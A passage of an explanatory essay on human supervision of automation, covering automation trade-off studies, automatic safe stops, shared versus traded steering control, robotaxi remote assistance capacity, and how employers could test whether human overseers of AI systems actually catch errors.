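Most participants in the 18 studies were students, and experienced operators may behave differently. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. It found no such trade-off and concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

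Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested how operators handle a plant fault, rather than a failure of the automation. A valve failed, but the automation, a computerised system that helped operators follow procedures, kept working throughout. Operators might well handle a faulty valve better with a working system, but this doesn't show how they would cope if the system gave them the wrong step. The experiment also had few crews, and the operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. These are good reasons to doubt that Jamieson and Skraaning refuted the effect, but they aren't evidence that it occurs in real control rooms, which Wickens and colleagues accept is an open question.

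It is also hard to predict which people will cope well when automation fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* found that people who were more engaged in the task resumed manual control faster under higher automation. But it did not reproduce earlier findings that trust and fatigue affected how quickly people resumed control. An employer would learn more from staging a failure than from asking supervisors how much they trust the system.

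### Stopping automatically

If R is too low, the simplest solution may be to design the system so that it doesn't need rescuing. Bainbridge's remedy, automatic shutdown, suits processes that are simple and cheap to stop. Others, such as an aircraft in flight, have to be stabilised instead, and whether a person or a machine should do this depends mostly on how much time there is to act.

An operator can take charge if the process can safely run on for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops somewhat faster, thoroughly practised responses may gain time, but only if the training covers every category of failure. If the response needs more actions than a person can complete, the automation should perform some of them. Bainbridge thought that failures that become dangerous within seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response, whatever it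 costs. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

A safe stop can be useful even if it does not always work. In the first example, where supervisors rescued 65% of failures, suppose the car stopped safely in 80% of the remaining cases. The average time between failures that neither the driver nor the car handled would rise from 28,000 to about 142,000 hours. This assumes that the car can still stop safely in situations the driver fails to handle. If mud on a camera causes the failure and also prevents the car from detecting the hard shoulder, the benefit will be smaller. Stopping in a fast lane can also be dangerous.

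Engineers can also make failures easier to notice. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, a controller might keep opening a valve to make up for a leak, so the temperature looks normal until the valve is fully open. An alarm for unusual valve movements would warn the operator earlier than an alarm for temperature alone.

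### Sharing control or taking turns

Another option is to give the person more of the work. For example, a carmaker could remove automated steering and keep only warnings and emergency braking. The driver would stay involved and get more practice, but would also make the steering errors that the automation used to prevent.

Shared control is a compromise in which the person and the automation perform the task at the same time, rather than taking turns as they do in traded control. In haptic shared control, the driver holds the steering wheel and feels it being pushed towards the path the automation has planned. The driver can follow the push or resist it without switching the system off.

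De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated shared and traded control in front of students for ten years, then wrote up their arguments in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022). Abbink argues that traded control causes most of the familiar problems of automation, including lost skills and poor situation awareness. In his view, it works in aviation because airlines select and train pilots, put two of them in the cockpit and usually give them more time than drivers have. Under shared control, a driver feels the steering all the time, and so should notice a mistake sooner and already have both hands in place to correct it.

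His most striking evidence is a simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who shared control with the automation stayed on the road, while all those who had left the steering to it drove off the road.

Joost de Winter replies that such a failure, at the worst possible moment, is rare, and that the everyday benefits of shared control are small. In one experiment on a narrow road, drivers stayed an average of 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 cm without it, but they also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106. The driver and the automation can also push the wheel in opposite directions when only one of them is steering to change lanes. Shared control may not preserve skill either, because research on learning movements suggests that physical guidance doesn't help people learn and may hinder them.

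De Winter's strongest argument is that a person can spoil an automated system's correct action. He uses results from a simulator experiment on steering around a pedestrian, and supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, he expects 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares control with the driver and pushes the wheel hard, and 228 if it shares control but pushes gently. A gentle push lets drivers correct the automation's rare mistakes, but also lets them override it when it is right.

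That is a good argument for automatic emergency steering, where a person has almost no time to help. It applies much less to ordinary lane keeping, where the driver may have several seconds to correct a gradual error. Abbink excludes emergency systems from the comparison for this reason. De Winter thinks the exclusion removes an inconvenient counterexample.

Bastiaan Petermeijer, the third author, thinks traded control suits simple environments such as motorways, if the car can give the driver long notice and bring itself to safety. He thinks shared control suits roads where nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have. Even Abbink accepts traded control once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility for it.

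This division is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Few experiments have compared the two arrangements using the same automation, and most of the results come from simulators. Petermeijer also points out that drivers can have their hands on the wheel without paying attention. Shared control probably improves a driver's chance of acting in time more reliably than their chance of noticing a problem.

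### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A driverless car can request help from someone in an office. According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), the robotaxi company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. With about one agent for every 43 vehicles, the agents could not watch every car the way a Level 2 driver watches the road.

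The agents have a narrower job. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they advise the car but do not drive it, and that only a team based in the United States can move a stopped vehicle. Remote assistance therefore depends heavily on the car detecting its own problems. When a car detects one and stops, this can work well, because the agent starts with a clear request and usually has time to think. But if the car misreads a situation with high confidence, it will drive on without requesting help.

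How much to rely on the supervisor also depends on how many cars need help at once. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests that they overwhelmed the remote assistance system. Groups of cars stood motionless at junctions. If each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes a minute, 50 of the 70 agents are kept busy. If the cars start asking twice an hour, 100 requests arrive every minute, the agents can answer 70, and the queue grows by 30 a minute. Many answers then come late, even though the agents are as skilled as before.

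A remote operator's advice can also be wrong. In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about their remote operators. All said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but according to Markey's office (2026), a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The companies also set their own limits for safe connection delays. Markey's office argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards than one with a human backup, which is reasonable because no one in the car can correct a late or mistaken answer.

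Waymo requires its agents to hold driving licences, and checks their driving history, criminal record and spatial recognition. Tesla says its remote staff, who all work in the United States, know local road rules better than overseas staff. These facts concern the agents' backgrounds. A company could measure their performance by sending them recorded or simulated requests during ordinary shifts and scoring how often they give safe advice in time, including when many requests arrive at once.

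### What supervisors prevent

The formula for R treats the supervisor as a spare part with a known failure rate. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object, in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, that engineers have long compared people with machines and so regarded variation in what people do as a defect. But designers can't foresee everything that happens at work, and systems function largely because people adjust what they do to fill the gaps.

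Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from operating theatres. When hospitals introduced a new patient-monitoring system, anaesthetic teams found that its display did not suit heart surgery. They worked out a long set-up routine to get the readings they needed on one screen, and repeated it before each operation. A manager who checked only whether staff followed the official procedure might have counted this as a deviation. Hollnagel and Dekker also cite evidence that, in situations a procedure's writers did not imagine, departing from it can be safer than following it.

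Such adjustments can make R misleading, because when a supervisor prevents a failure, there is no failure to rescue. Suppose a car has one recorded failure every 10,000 hours, but the driver also prevents one every 5,000 hours by taking over before junctions that the car handles badly. Without the driver, the car would fail three times in 10,000 hours. A company that looked only at the recorded failures would greatly underestimate what the driver contributes.

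Hollnagel and Dekker do not measure how often variation helps and how often it does harm, though. Departing from the procedure can do harm, as when a driver looks at a phone. Before replacing a supervisor who scores badly in staged failures, an employer should find out which problems that person prevents on ordinary days. Hollnagel and Dekker suggest asking workers why their way of doing something makes sense and what hinders them.

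### Evidence of competence

The European Union's AI Act requires competent human overseers for some AI systems. An employer who wants to know whether an overseer is competent needs evidence that the person has caught and corrected the system's errors, regardless of which documents a regulator would accept. Course certificates and years of service don't show what the person does when the system is wrong.

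The most direct evidence would come from planting harmless failures, as airports do with X-ray screeners. If the overseer checks an AI system that sorts job applications, the employer could occasionally insert an invented application that the system has wrongly rejected. The employer would then record whether the overseer notices the error, makes the right correction and does so before the rejection goes out. The invented cases should include different kinds of error. The employer should also insert correct decisions that look odd, to measure how often the overseer overrules the system needlessly.

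A small number of cases leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an overseer rescues 13 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. If the system fails once every 10,000 hours, an unrescued failure would then occur every 18,000 to 55,000 hours. By the rule of three, even an overseer who rescues all 20 could still miss about one failure in seven over the long run. At one surprise a month, collecting 20 cases would take nearly two years, and both the overseer's skill and the system may change in that time.

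The results apply only to the system and workload that the employer tested. The employer needs to repeat the tests after a major software update or a long absence by the supervisor, or if the supervisor has to handle many more cases per hour. If an error would do irreversible harm before anyone could respond, no evidence of the supervisor's competence would justify relying on them alone, and the employer would need an automatic safeguard or a delay before the system's decisions take effect.
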